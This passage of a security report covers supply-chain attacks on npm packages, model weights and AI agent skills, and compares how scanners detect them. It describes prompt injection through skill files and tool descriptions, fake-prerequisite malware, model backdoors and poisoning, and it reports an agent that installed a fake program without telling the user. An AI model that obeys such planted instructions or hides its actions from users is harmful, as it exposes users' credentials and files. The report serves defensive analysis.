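3. When the release workflow ran, the planted code took the workflow's short-lived identity token from the machine's memory and used it to publish and sign packages.

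The attacker published 84 malicious package versions across 42 packages. The packages' attestations correctly named the repository, workflow and branch, but the build had included the attacker's code.

SLSA's Build Level 2, which npm's attestations meet, requires a hosted build service and an authenticated record of the build. Level 3 also requires the service to prevent builds from affecting one another or accessing signing keys, which would have blocked this attack. Level 3 would not help if a maintainer accepted malicious source code, because the service would build that code too.

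In a similar case on 1 June, attackers used a maintainer's account to publish more than 30 malicious packages under Red Hat's name, according to BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*. They put a counterfeit release workflow on temporary branches, and npm accepted it. But npm's attestations record the branch, so a user who accepted only releases from the main branch could have rejected these. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports another malicious package with a valid attestation in September.

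Some maintainers may be safer without an automated pipeline. The OpenJS Foundation's *Publishing securely on npm* rates publishing from a maintainer's own computer, with strong two-factor login, as the most secure option for many projects. However, users then get no independent record of how the maintainer built the package.

Other defences can work even when the attestation is wrong. Both TanStack workflow runs that released malware ended in failure, so an alert for packages published by failed runs could have caught the attack within minutes. Independent groups can also rebuild a package from its source on their own machines. If the build is reproducible, meaning the same source always gives the same file, any difference from the published package points to tampering. Since September, maintainers who use npm's staging area can also approve a release only after a malware scan has finished,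 according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026).

### The npm trusted-publishing flaw of October 2026

Trusted publishing also depends on the registry identifying the right repository. In October, the security company Bloom Security disclosed that npm had sometimes failed to do this. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) quotes the disclosure by researcher Golan Myers.

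A maintainer who sets up trusted publishing tells npm which GitHub repository may release the package. GitHub gives every repository a number that stays the same if the owner renames or moves it. But until the repository had published its first version, npm checked only the repository's name. As Myers noted, someone else who had taken over that name would also pass the check.

If the maintainer renamed, moved or deleted the repository before that first release, the old name could become available. An attacker could register it, add a workflow with the expected filename and publish new versions of the package without stealing anything. An abandoned Hugging Face account name creates much the same problem for models.

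Bloom tested the whole attack on its own package. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the resulting release had a valid attestation, which named the attacker's repository. Bloom found more than 1,500 exposed packages with over a million combined downloads a month. That averages several hundred each, so most were fairly obscure. GitHub already retires the names of some busy repositories, and Bloom counted only names that an attacker could still claim. Myers said nobody knows whether attackers used the flaw.

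Bloom reported the problem on 6 June, and GitHub confirmed it three days later. On 2 October, GitHub announced that any new trusted-publishing arrangement would expire unless the repository published successfully within 48 hours. The first release ties the arrangement to the repository's permanent ID number. An attacker can therefore use an abandoned name for at most two days, whereas before there was no time limit.

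Bloom argues that coding agents make such flaws more dangerous. It estimates that agents install close to 350 packages a month on a typical developer's machine, not counting dependencies, which is too many for a person to check every publisher by hand.

### What a build record for weights would need

A package's build record can point to a source repository that people can read. A build record for model weights would have to specify the exact training data and its order, the code and software versions, the settings, and, for a fine-tuned model, the starting weights. It would also have to cover every later change, such as safety training or conversion to another format.

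The record would also need to include the random numbers used in training. In the stronger of the theorems by Goldwasser and colleagues, the attacker follows the official procedure but hides a backdoor in the choice of random numbers. To rule this out, the developer would have to take the numbers from a source that nobody involved in the training could control.

Checking such a record is much harder than rebuilding a package. Repeating the full training of a large model costs about as much as the original run, and few developers publish all their training data. Even if nobody has cheated, the repeat may produce different weights, and therefore a different hash. Graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which changes the rounding, and these tiny differences build up.

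A more practical check would be to repeat short stretches of training between saved checkpoints and allow for small rounding differences. This would catch tampering only in the repeated stretches. If the developer had tampered with one of 1,000 stretches and the checker repeated 20 at random, the chance of finding it would be 2%. Allowing for rounding could also hide a very small edit.

Fine-tuning is easier to check because it is much cheaper. One fine-tuning run poisoned an open-weight model for under $100, and repeating a run that small should cost about the same. If uploaders published their data and code, other people could check many of the modified models on Hugging Face.

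A verified training record would rule out secret edits like PoisonGPT's, because no step in the training would account for them, but it would not rule out poisoned data. A perfect record of the training runs by Souly and colleagues would list all 250 poisoned documents with correct hashes, and a reader would still have to recognise them as malicious.

### Bills of materials for AI

The two main formats for software bills of materials are CycloneDX, which has included fields for models and datasets since 2023, and SPDX, which has included them since 2024. An entry for a model can name its developer, the model it derives from, its training datasets and its licence. The support assistant's inventory should include the exact revision of its model and the calendar skill, as well as LiteLLM and everything it installs.

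An inventory is most useful after someone else has found a problem. On 24 March, a company with an up-to-date inventory that covered developers' laptops as well as servers could have checked within minutes whether any of its machines had LiteLLM 1.82.8.

A bill of materials is only as accurate as the information its author has. The malicious code in LiteLLM was inside the package itself, so a list of the package's dependencies would have looked normal. Similarly, a model's entry might name a dataset that nobody knew contained poisoned documents. But if researchers later discovered the poisoning, a company could use the bill of materials to find out which of its models had used that dataset.

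In May 2025, security agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly recommended hashes and signatures for training data. Their guidance warns, among other things, about datasets that are lists of web addresses. An attacker can buy an expired address on the list and put poisoned text there for the next developer who downloads the dataset. If the dataset's creator recorded a hash of each page, the developer can detect the change and discard the page. But a page that was already poisoned when the creator recorded its hash will pass the check.

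## Attacks through agent skills and plugins

Hashes and signatures do little to protect the support company if the publisher of its calendar skill is the attacker, as in most known attacks through skills. A skill can be a single text file, so almost anyone can write one.

### How an agent loads a skill

An agent may have dozens of skills installed, and showing the model all their instructions at once would leave less room for the task itself. The agent therefore loads a skill in three steps, which Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, describe:

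1. When a session starts, the agent reads the header of each SKILL.md file, which includes the skill's name and description.
2. When a user's request matches a description, the agent loads the rest of that file as guidance for the task.
3. When the instructions call for a script, the agent runs it.

The calendar skill's description is therefore in the support assistant's context even when a customer is asking about a refund, but the model reads the full instructions only when someone wants to book a call. An attacker can exploit each step by writing a description that gets the skill chosen too often, or by including harmful instructions or a harmful script.

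A skill shares its agent's access, which is normally the user's own. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, point out that skills usually get these privileges with little or no further confirmation. According to the security company Snyk (2026), a skill in OpenClaw can send messages from the user's accounts and alter the memory the agent keeps between sessions.

### Malicious code, malicious instructions and split attacks

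Guo and colleagues divide attacks into three types, according to where the attacker puts the harmful part.

In a code attack, the malicious code is in the skill's scripts or in a code block inside SKILL.md. One real skill, math-calculator, opened a reverse shell when the agent ran its calculation script. Guo and colleagues found functionally identical code in a malicious PyPI package, with only the attacker's address changed.

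In an instruction attack, the harmful part is ordinary text. Liu and colleagues found an email skill that told the agent to blind-copy the attacker on messages without asking or telling the user. The attack needed no malicious code because the agent could use its normal email tool.

In a split attack, a skill's instructions and a script each carry out part of the attack. SKILL.md might tell the agent to download a settings file, which a script later loads and acts on. Someone who read only the instructions or only the script could miss the attack, because downloading a file and reading settings each look normal on their own.

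Guo and colleagues tested how reliably each type works by generating 3,757 malicious skills and running them in an isolated environment with OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. They confirmed 94.5% of the code attacks, 91.9% of the split attacks and 75.8% of the instruction attacks. The last figure overstates how often instruction attacks succeed, because the researchers also counted one as confirmed if the agent noticed the malicious text and refused to follow it.

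Hiding the instructions made them less effective. The researchers confirmed 89.7% of the instruction attacks in which the whole skill served as cover for the harmful purpose, but only 62.5% of those that used comments, invisible characters or similar tricks.

Some attacks continue after the task is over. A real skill called project-init had a setup script that added a hook to Claude Code's settings. A hook is a command that the agent runs automatically at a certain point, in this case the start of every session. The hook downloaded and ran the attacker's code each time, even if the user never used the skill again.

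### Tool servers and poisoned descriptions

Third parties can also extend an agent with a tool server, a program that offers the agent functions such as "find free slots". Most tool servers use a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The server sends the agent a name and description for each tool, and the agent passes these to the model, which uses them to decide which tool to call.

A poisoned tool description contains instructions that an attacker has added for the model. For example, an attacker might use a calendar tool's description to instruct the model to read a file of passwords before calling the tool and include the file's contents in the request. The model may follow such instructions even if it never calls that tool, because it reads the descriptions in advance. The user may see only the tool's name. The operator of a remote server can also change a description after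 the user has approved the tool.

A tool server can be dangerous even if its descriptions are accurate. Liu and colleagues found a skill called Lark Agent that came with a tool-server configuration, including login credentials. The configuration connected anyone who installed the skill to the attacker's workspace, so anything the agent sent through the connection could end up there.

### ClawHavoc

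The largest known attack through skills took place on ClawHub, the registry where the support company got its calendar skill. In January 2026, OpenClaw was spreading very quickly, and nobody reviewed skills before they appeared on ClawHub.

Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc*, a report by the emergency response team of a Chinese security company, dates the first malicious skill to 27 January. On 31 January, seven accounts began a bulk upload of 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from one account. OpenSourceMalware's *clawdbot skills ganked your crypto* also counts 386 in this wave but says they were published over three days, after an earlier group of 28.

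*ClawHavoc* (2026), by the security company Koi, gave the campaign its name. Koi researcher Oren Yomtov audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub with the help of his OpenClaw agent, which had been installing skills from the registry. They found 341 malicious skills, 335 of which used nearly the same method.

That method was a fake prerequisite. The skill's documentation looked professional and, according to Antiy CERT, was 500 to 700 lines long and probably written by AI. Near the installation instructions, the attackers claimed that the skill would not work without a helper program, often called "openclaw-agent". They told Windows users to download a ZIP file from GitHub, open it with the password provided and run the program inside. The password kept antivirus scanners from seeing the contents. They told Mac users to copy a command from a text-sharing site and paste it into the terminal.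 The command was encoded to make it hard to see that it fetched a program from the attackers' server.

The skill itself could therefore contain almost no code. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) examines one such skill, which claimed to provide data from Yahoo Finance. No antivirus engine flagged it, because the malware was in the separate download.

More than 100 of the skills were disguised as cryptocurrency tools. Others were presented as YouTube video summarisers, or were named with misspellings of ClawHub's own command-line tool. Seventeen were advertised as connecting an agent to Google services, including Calendar, so the support company could have found one while looking for a way to book calls. The fake prerequisites gave instructions for Windows and macOS, so they were unlikely to compromise a Linux server. A developer who first tried the skill on a laptop would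 have been at greater risk.

On Macs, the download was Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. Koi lists what it takes:

- passwords from the browser and from the Mac's built-in password store
- data from more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet
- Telegram chats
- keys for logging in to other machines
- documents from common folders.

The samples Trend Micro analyzed displayed a fake system message to get the user's login password. The samples did not collect .env files, where developers often keep keys for AI models, and Trend Micro could not explain why. The Windows program could record keystrokes.

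The six malicious skills outside the main campaign worked differently. Two offered a working search of Polymarket, a site for betting on future events, and ran the attacker's command whenever someone searched. Another, disguised as a weather assistant, sent the attacker OpenClaw's settings file, which can contain keys for paid AI services.

By 3 February, ClawHub's maintainers had removed many of the skills by hand. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, added a way to report skills, and the registry began hiding any skill that three users had reported. Antiy CERT thought these steps were necessary but far from sufficient. On 5 February, it could still download 60 malicious packages from one account, which together had 14,285 downloads. The download count does not measure how many people installed the fake helper program. ClawHub later added automated scanning.

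### Why the counts of malicious skills differ

Reports on ClawHavoc give totals of 341, 824 and 1,184. The 1,184 figure predates the 824 figure, so the totals don't show steady growth in the campaign.

Koi counted 341 malicious skills on ClawHub at the start of February by checking the skills then available. Antiy CERT counted 1,184 on 5 February using the registry's upload history, which included packages that had already been removed. On 16 February, when the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills, Koi raised its total to 824.

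Antiy CERT's total also covers a wider range of attacks, including the weather assistant and the Polymarket skills, which Koi had kept separate from ClawHavoc. In their survey of agent skills, Jiang and colleagues attribute "nearly 1,200 malicious skills" to the ClawHavoc campaign. That count is reasonable if ClawHavoc means every malicious skill on ClawHub up to that date, but too high if it means only the campaign Koi identified.

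Snyk's audit, also from 5 February, found far fewer malicious skills. Snyk scanned 3,984 skills from ClawHub and skills.sh, a registry run by the cloud company Vercel, and its staff confirmed 76 as malicious. The number is probably low partly because ClawHub had already started removing skills and partly because a person had to confirm each case. The headline of Snyk's article refers to "1467 malicious payloads", but that figure counts every skill with a security flaw, including careless handling of passwords by honest authors.

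In the largest survey, the security company ESET examined 900,000 skills in public repositories, according to *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026). The number ESET blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to more than 3,000 during the first half of 2026.

| Source | Date (2026) | Skills examined | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | January | 98,380 on two other registries | 157 |
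| Koi | 1 February | 2,857 on ClawHub | 341 |
| Antiy CERT | 5 February | ClawHub's upload history | 1,184 |
| Snyk | 5 February | 3,984 on ClawHub and skills.sh | 76 |
| Koi | 16 February | ClawHub, with over 10,700 skills | 824 |
| ESET, reported by Palmer | January to June | 900,000 in public repositories | Over 3,000 |

About 12% of the skills in Koi's first audit were malicious, compared with 0.16% in the study by Liu and colleagues. Part of this gap arises because they used different registries. Koi audited ClawHub just after attackers had flooded it, whereas Liu and colleagues used skills.rest and skillsmp.com, which mainly list skills collected automatically from GitHub.

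Liu and colleagues also required stronger evidence. They first searched all 98,380 skills for suspicious patterns and found 4,287 candidates. They then ran each candidate in an isolated environment with fake passwords and keys, and watched what it did. Of these, 762 behaved suspiciously, and two researchers independently reviewed every one before confirming 157.

The true number on those registries could be much higher. The tests lasted only 60 seconds, and the researchers found that 93% of a sample of 413 unconfirmed candidates contained triggers the tests had not activated. Some of those triggers may be harmless, so the sample does not provide a better estimate.

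More than half of the 157 malicious skills came from one publisher, whose 85 skills imitated well-known brands. Each included the line "Your credentials, your choice" but installed a program from the attacker's server. Another attacker copied a legitimate skill for making PowerPoint presentations and added three lines to a 484-line file, instructing the agent to run a "backup script" that uploaded the user's files. Another skill redirected the agent's requests meant for Anthropic's Claude models to the attacker's server, where the attacker could read every prompt. The registries removed all 157 skills after the researchers reported them.

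### Campaigns after ClawHavoc

In June 2026, Unit 42 reported five malicious skills it had found on ClawHub between February and May. Two of them, published on 17 May for users of the financial charting service TradingView, used the ClawHavoc method with a different server and password stealer. A third delivered Atomic Stealer and included 22 megabytes of filler to make the file too large for some scanners.

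The other two made money through the agent's normal work. One claimed to give advice on banks and brokers. It told the agent to download a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website before answering any financial question, and to always use the referral links in that list. The publisher could change the recommendations without changing the skill, so pinning the skill's hash would not have prevented this.

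The last skill had agents send cryptocurrency to a shared wallet that its operator controlled. The operator could buy some of a new token at a low price, use the money in the wallet to launch it, and sell at a profit when outsiders mistook the agents' activity for real demand.

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, from August 2026, describes a campaign in which the skills were harmless at first. On 2 July, an attacker copied the entire code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a GitHub account with a similar name. The copied skills appeared on skills.sh by 5 July, identical to the originals. On 11 July, once the skills had thousands of installations, the attacker added a malicious setup guide. A company that reviewed the skills on 5 July and later updated them without another review would have installed the malicious version.

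The attacker put the harmful command in the setup guide, not in the main SKILL.md files. Those files described legitimate tasks and directed the agent to the guide only if Paperclip was not already running. The guide listed the attacker's copy of Paperclip as the only supported version and instructed the agent to download and run a script. The script searched more than 100 locations for passwords, keys and settings files, including those of AI coding tools.

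By 2 August, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installations for this group of skills. Zenity Labs stresses that this is not a count of separate users. Several of the skills had individual counts close to 300,000, so if people usually installed the whole group together, the group was installed closer to 300,000 times. That figure could still include repeated and automated installations.

The same attacker uploaded two password-stealing packages to PyPI in July. Researchers caught the first in under two hours and the second in under one, while the malicious skills stayed on skills.sh for three weeks. Vercel and GitHub removed the skills within 12 hours of Zenity Labs' report. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Zenity Labs also found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills and hundreds of empty package names that someone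 had reserved.

The newest large campaign is TrojanPony, which AIR Security disclosed on 26 November. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026), an attacker had been publishing supposedly improved copies of popular coding skills since July. Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* also reports that one copy was still available on skills.sh.

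The fake skills contain a genuine updater for the text editor Notepad++, with a valid signature from its developer. When the updater starts, it loads a library file from the same folder, and the attacker has put a malicious one there. The signature covers the updater but not the library.

AIR Security counted 487 public repositories that still contained the malware. Of these, 413 were forks (copies of someone else's repository), and 20 belonged to real developers whose projects the attacker had altered with a stolen GitHub token. Like the installation counts for the Paperclip skills, this number does not measure how many people ran the malware.

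### Whether "install this first" is prompt injection

Snyk reports that 91% of its confirmed malicious skills used prompt injection. Guo and colleagues describe prompt injection as "nearly absent" from the 703 real malicious skills they collected from ClawHub, partly by recovering deleted ones from repository history. The samples overlap, since both include the skills moltbookagent and publish-dist. Most of the disagreement comes from how the researchers classified the fake prerequisite.

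Snyk's 91% figure is the share of confirmed malicious skills that triggered its scanner's prompt-injection rule, or about 69 of 76. The rule covers any hidden or deceptive instruction outside the skill's stated purpose, including an encoded command. Snyk's article shows the scanner's output for a fake ClawHub tool with a prerequisite like those in ClawHavoc, where the rule flagged the encoded installation command.

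The same prerequisite also triggered Snyk's rules for malicious code and suspicious downloads, each of which flagged 100% of the confirmed skills. A single paragraph telling someone to install a program can trigger all three rules, so the percentages do not show that the attackers used separate techniques, although Snyk concludes that attackers usually combine prompt injection with traditional malware.

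Guo and colleagues classified their 703 skills mainly by the harm each did. Of these, 607 (86.3%) used a fake prerequisite, which they treated as malware delivery. Only 12 (1.7%) tried to change the agent's goals, identity or rules. Those 12 include the two skills that also appear in Snyk's sample, and one of the scripts rewrote the agent's purpose so that it would serve the attacker and spread the same message to other agents.

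However, the paper is inconsistent about whether a fake prerequisite counts as prompt injection. Before presenting these results, it uses a fake prerequisite from a fake Google Workspace skill as its main example of prompt injection. If all 607 skills counted as prompt injection, the total would be between 86% and 88%, close to Snyk's 91%. The exact figure depends on whether any of the 12 also used a fake prerequisite.

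| What counts as prompt injection | Share of the 703 skills |
|---|---|
| Only attempts to change the agent's goals, identity or rules | 1.7% |
| Those attempts and fake prerequisites | 86% to 88% |

It is unclear from the wording of the prerequisites which definition is right. Most were instructions for a person to visit a page or paste a command into the terminal, so Antiy CERT treats them as a way of deceiving users. But the agent reads the text too, and it may act on it. When Trend Micro tried one of these skills with OpenAI's GPT-4o, the agent either installed the fake program without telling the user or kept asking the user to install it. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the agent recognised the trick and stopped. Both are older models, but the test shows that the same sentence can work as prompt injection on one computer and as an ordinary scam on another.

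The higher figure is the better guide to how often attackers used text to get their malware installed, and the lower figure to how often they tried to take control of the agent itself. The lower figure depends heavily on ClawHavoc, though, and two accounts published 81% of the sample. If none of the 12 attempts to control the agent used a fake prerequisite, they would make up 12.5% of the 96 skills without one. Liu and colleagues found a similar share on other registries, where 24 of 157 malicious skills, or 15%, contained instructions to override the agent's rules.

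Attackers can also make such instructions hard for people to see. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) describes ways they do this, based on an analysis of 35,878 submitted skills.

The choice of definition affects how a company would respond. A fake prerequisite works only if the downloaded program runs, so blocking unknown programs stops the attack whether the attacker fooled the user or the agent. The same block would not stop the email skill that secretly copied messages to an attacker, because the agent was using a tool its owner wanted it to have.

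## Detecting and containing malicious skills

The support company can try to detect a malicious calendar skill before installing it, and can limit the harm if it installs one anyway. Several companies offer scanners for skills. The best ones catch nearly every attack in tests, but they also flag so many harmless skills that the staff of a large registry could not check every alert.

### How well scanners find malicious skills

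Guo and colleagues tested 12 scanners on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. Two products count twice among the 12 because each can run with or without a language model. The malicious skills were 3,214 generated ones that the researchers had confirmed by running them, the 703 real ones from ClawHub, and 27 that scanner developers use to test their own products. The harmless skills came from the most downloaded on ClawHub.

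The simpler scanners apply fixed rules, such as flagging any command that downloads and runs a program. Others give a language model a skill's instructions and scripts together and have it judge what the skill is for. The table shows four of the 12 scanners.

| Scanner | Method | Code attacks caught | Instruction attacks caught | Split attacks caught | Harmless skills flagged (of 4,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
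| Sentry Skill Scanner, full mode | Rules and a language model | 99.8% | 97.6% | 99.8% | 937 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, full mode | Rules and a language model | 96.5% | 83.1% | 98.9% | 1,465 |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | Language model | 99.2% | 74.8% | 99.1% | 620 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, rules only | Rules | 46.9% | 18.7% | 72.0% | 384 |

Sentry's scanner caught 97.6% of the instruction attacks, but most of the other detectors did much worse on instructions than on code. The paper's abstract says that the strongest detector "collapses" on prompt injection, which is wrong for Sentry's scanner.

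Attacks that only change what the agent tells the user, for instance by adding biased advice, were the hardest to catch. AI-Infra-Guard caught 35.8% of them, and Cisco's full scanner caught 32.1%. They are hard to detect because harmless skills also tell an agent how to answer. To distinguish a calendar skill that tells the agent to offer the earliest free slot from a malicious finance skill that tells it to recommend a particular bank, a scanner has to determine whose interest the instruction serves.

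False alarms have a similar cause. Many honest skills install a helper program, run commands or ask for a key. Li and colleagues estimate that about 910 of the 48,682 skills on ClawHub in March 2026 contained a risky installation instruction, such as one to download a script and run it immediately. Most of these instructions presumably came from honest authors, but they look much like the fake prerequisites in ClawHavoc.

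The false-alarm counts in the table may be too low for some scanners. ClawHub had already screened the harmless skills, so a scanner that works like ClawHub's own would rarely flag them. On the other hand, the scanners that use a language model ran on small, cheap models, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. A stronger model might judge a skill's purpose better, at a higher price per scan.

### Why VirusTotal's score rose by 66 points

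VirusTotal runs each file through many antivirus engines. In Guo and colleagues' full test, it caught only 21.6% of the malicious skills but flagged just four harmless ones. When they counted only the 703 real skills, it caught 87.9% of the malicious ones, which put it near the top of the tools tested.

The real skills are much less varied than the generated ones. Of the 703 real skills, 609 delivered malware, mostly in the way ClawHavoc did, and VirusTotal caught 99.3% of those. It caught only 3 of the 33 real skills that stole credentials directly. Unlike VirusTotal, AI-Infra-Guard did worse on the real skills, catching 74.0% of them compared with 86.6% of the generated ones. Many of the real skills consisted of a short file and the name of a fake package, which gave AI-Infra-Guard's language model little to analyse.

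Guo and colleagues conclude that testing on real skills alone is misleading. A company that mainly fears another ClawHavoc might reasonably disagree, since the 87.9% comes from real attacks. But even for those attacks the figure is probably too high, because the researchers found the skills through public reports, so antivirus companies had already had time to learn to recognise the malware. When VirusTotal examined the fake Yahoo Finance skill from ClawHavoc, no engine flagged it.

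### Why combining two kinds of scanner did not work

A skill contains both code and text, so a company might run a scanner for malicious packages alongside a detector for prompt injection. Guo and colleagues tried this with five package scanners and six prompt-injection detectors.

Most of these tools either flagged nearly everything or missed most attacks. Microsoft's OSSGadget caught 97.3% of the malicious skills but also flagged 3,587 of the 4,000 harmless ones. Datadog's GuardDog flagged 49 harmless skills but caught only 15.4% of the malicious ones. A prompt-injection detector called Attention Tracker flagged every skill in the test.

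Pairing the tools still meant a trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. When an alert from either tool was enough, some pairs caught every malicious skill, but the pairs with the highest recall also flagged most or all of the harmless ones. When both tools had to agree, some pairs raised no false alarms but caught at most 5% of the attacks. Other tests combined Sentry's scanner or AI-Infra-Guard with one tool of each kind. Requiring all three tools to agree cut the false-alarm rate to between 1.2% and 1.6%, but recall fell to about 36%.

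These combinations miss the problem in the PowerPoint skill with the added "backup script." A script that uploads files, and an instruction to run it, are normal in a skill for making backups but are theft in one for making presentations. A package scanner can report the upload and an injection detector can examine the instruction, but neither checks whether a presentation skill has any reason to upload files.

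Some newer detectors try to make that comparison. MalSkills maps how a skill's files and dependencies connect, then analyzes the whole map. Semia builds a structured description of the skill and audits that description, while SkillProbe uses AI agents as auditors. Guo and colleagues mention all three but did not test them, so any results their developers report are not comparable with those in the table above.

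### How many alerts are correct

As with backdoored models, most alerts will be false alarms if malicious skills are rare. Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380. Suppose a scanner catches 90% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Of those 98,380 skills, it would flag about 141 malicious ones and 982 harmless ones, so about one alert in eight would be correct.

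No scanner that Guo and colleagues tested was that good on both measures. The table below applies the scanners' measured rates to the same 98,380 skills.

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught (of 157) | Harmless skills flagged | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical scanner: 90% recall, 1% false alarms | 141 | 982 | 1 in 8 |
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full mode | 154 | 23,009 | 1 in 150 |
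| AI-Infra-Guard | 136 | 15,225 | 1 in 113 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 45 | 2,014 | 1 in 46 |
| VirusTotal | 34 | 98 | 1 in 4 |

These estimates are rough because the attacks on those registries differ from the ones in the test, but they give an idea of the work involved. Li and colleagues took about two person-months to review 3,428 flagged cases by hand for their own study. At that pace, one person would need more than a year to review the alerts from Sentry's scanner.

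A scanner's alerts are more likely to be correct when malicious skills are more common. Snyk's February audit confirmed 76 malicious skills among 3,984. About 64% of the hypothetical scanner's alerts would be correct on that sample. Koi found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub just after the ClawHavoc uploads, and about 92% of the scanner's alerts would be correct there.

The support company is in an easier position than a registry. If it is choosing between three calendar skills, a false alarm takes a few minutes of reading to check, so it can tolerate a scanner that flags too much. It should also read any skill that passes, including the pages the skill links to.

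### A skill that changed after its scan

In June 2026, AIR, the security company that later disclosed TrojanPony, described a test of how people and registries vet skills. It had published a harmless fake skill called brand-landingpage in a popular marketplace and promoted it with an Instagram advertisement.

*A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) describes a skill that contained no malicious code but pointed agents to a web page that AIR could rewrite at any time after the scan. Every scanner AIR tried, including ones from Cisco and NVIDIA, marked the skill safe. AIR then changed the page, and the resulting payload did nothing except collect the user's email address.

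This is consistent with the high scores of Cisco's scanner in the other test. The skills in that test already contained their attacks when the scanner examined them, whereas brand-landingpage had nothing harmful to find until AIR changed the page. As with the skill that gave banking advice, pinning the hash would not have helped.

The Hacker News (2026) reports that the skill reached roughly 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts, but it attributes that number to AIR, and no independent count supports it. In September, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* went further, saying the company had "seized control of over 26,000 agents". An agent that follows instructions from a stranger's web page might well do more than send an email address, but AIR did not test that with its payload. The number is better evidence of how many agents loaded the skill than of how many an attacker could have controlled.

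AIR also reports that 925 skills already in use were hijacked through takeovers of their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents. These figures, too, come only from AIR.

Tool servers create the same gap between review and use, since their operators can change them after approval. Red Hat (2026) points out that such a change happens outside the plugin's repository, so it triggers no review or automated check. Pinning a server's address does not prevent these changes, so a company that does this still "trusts an endpoint on someone else's terms".

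If a skill links to a page of instructions, the company can copy the page into the skill's folder, review the copy and remove the link. The copy will go out of date, so someone has to update and review it from time to time. Copying does not work for a tool server, because the agent needs live answers from it.

### Plugin4Shell

A plugin marketplace can also guard against later changes by pinning each plugin to a commit, an exact snapshot of its code identified by a 40-character hash. Reviewers check that snapshot, and the agent should then install only that snapshot. On 17 September 2026, AIR disclosed a flaw it named Plugin4Shell, which let an attacker bypass the pin in four coding agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI.

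The agents requested the pinned commit but did not check which code they received. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) explains that Git allows a branch to have a name that looks just like a commit's hash. If a request could refer to either, Git may choose the branch. An attacker who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore put different code on such a branch, and the agent would install it but report that it had installed the pinned version. Gemini CLI had a related flaw with a different cause.

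A simple fix is for the agent to check which commit it downloaded and stop if that isn't the pinned commit.

AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because an agent can install the altered plugin without the user doing anything, but the attacker must first control the repository, either as the plugin's author or by taking over an account or project. AIR also says that a marketplace could block the branch trick by accepting plugins only from hosts that reject such branch names, which in practice means only GitHub. The trick would therefore not have worked on GitHub-hosted plugins, although this did not protect Gemini CLI. The "millions of agents" in AIR's headline are agents that could have been vulnerable, not agents that were attacked.

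AIR sells a plugin marketplace and a filter, and says neither was affected, so outside evidence matters. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the four companies' public pages in late September.

| Agent | Status according to AIR | What Digital Matters found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179 | GitHub dates the release to 16 June, but its notes do not mention the fix |
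| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 | The change log lists a new check on pinned plugins |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix | No sign of a fix in the change log |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned | Google had moved consumer users to another tool in June |

Codex's change log is the only public vendor record that clearly supports AIR's account of a fix. AIR says that Anthropic confirmed its fix on 17 June and that Google replied on 4 August that it was retiring Gemini CLI and would not repair it. Digital Matters reports that by 18 September none of the four companies had published a security advisory, and the flaw had no entry in the standard public list of vulnerabilities. GitHub's documentation still described pinned plugins as safe from later changes to a branch.

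A team that reads release notes to decide when to update would have had no reason to install the fixed version of Claude Code quickly. The support company's assistant runs on OpenClaw, which is not one of the four agents in AIR's report, but the company's developers may well use one of them. They can update Claude Code and Codex. For Copilot, they can restrict who may add plugin sources and compare the installed code with the reviewed commit.

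### Honest skills with dangerous flaws

A skill by an honest author can also let an attacker in. In November 2026, Li and colleagues published a study of all 48,682 skills that were on ClawHub in March. They looked for accidental flaws that an outsider could exploit through prompt injection, for example in an email or a web page.

Among the 3,128 skills whose dependency versions the researchers could determine, 1,555 (49.6%) used at least one version with a known vulnerability. In 78.3% of those skills, at least one vulnerability was already public when the author published the skill. Six months later, authors had upgraded or removed the vulnerable dependency in only 1.7% of the cases the researchers could check, even though they had released new versions of 55% of the affected skills.

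Few of these vulnerabilities were exploitable. The researchers recorded which function each vulnerability affects and checked whether input from the agent could reach it. It could in only 47 of the 1,555 skills (3.0%). Many of the others never used the vulnerable package while running, or used it without calling the affected function. Even among the 47, 15 could leak a password only if the user keeps it in one particular file.

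Mistakes in skill authors' own code were rarer than vulnerable dependencies but more dangerous. The researchers confirmed that in 315 skills, input from the agent could reach code that runs commands. In an isolated environment, they exploited 21 of the 22 mistakes of this general kind that they tried, but none of the 14 vulnerable dependencies they tried could be exploited in the same way. A registry that warned skill authors about every outdated dependency would therefore send hundreds of warnings about flaws an agent cannot reach, and might distract people from the 315 skills that need repair.

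### The test with and without a shell

Li and colleagues then gave an agent 200 skills that their scanner had flagged for such mistakes, and planted a harmless command in the material the agent was working on. The agent ran the command in 97 cases (48.5%).

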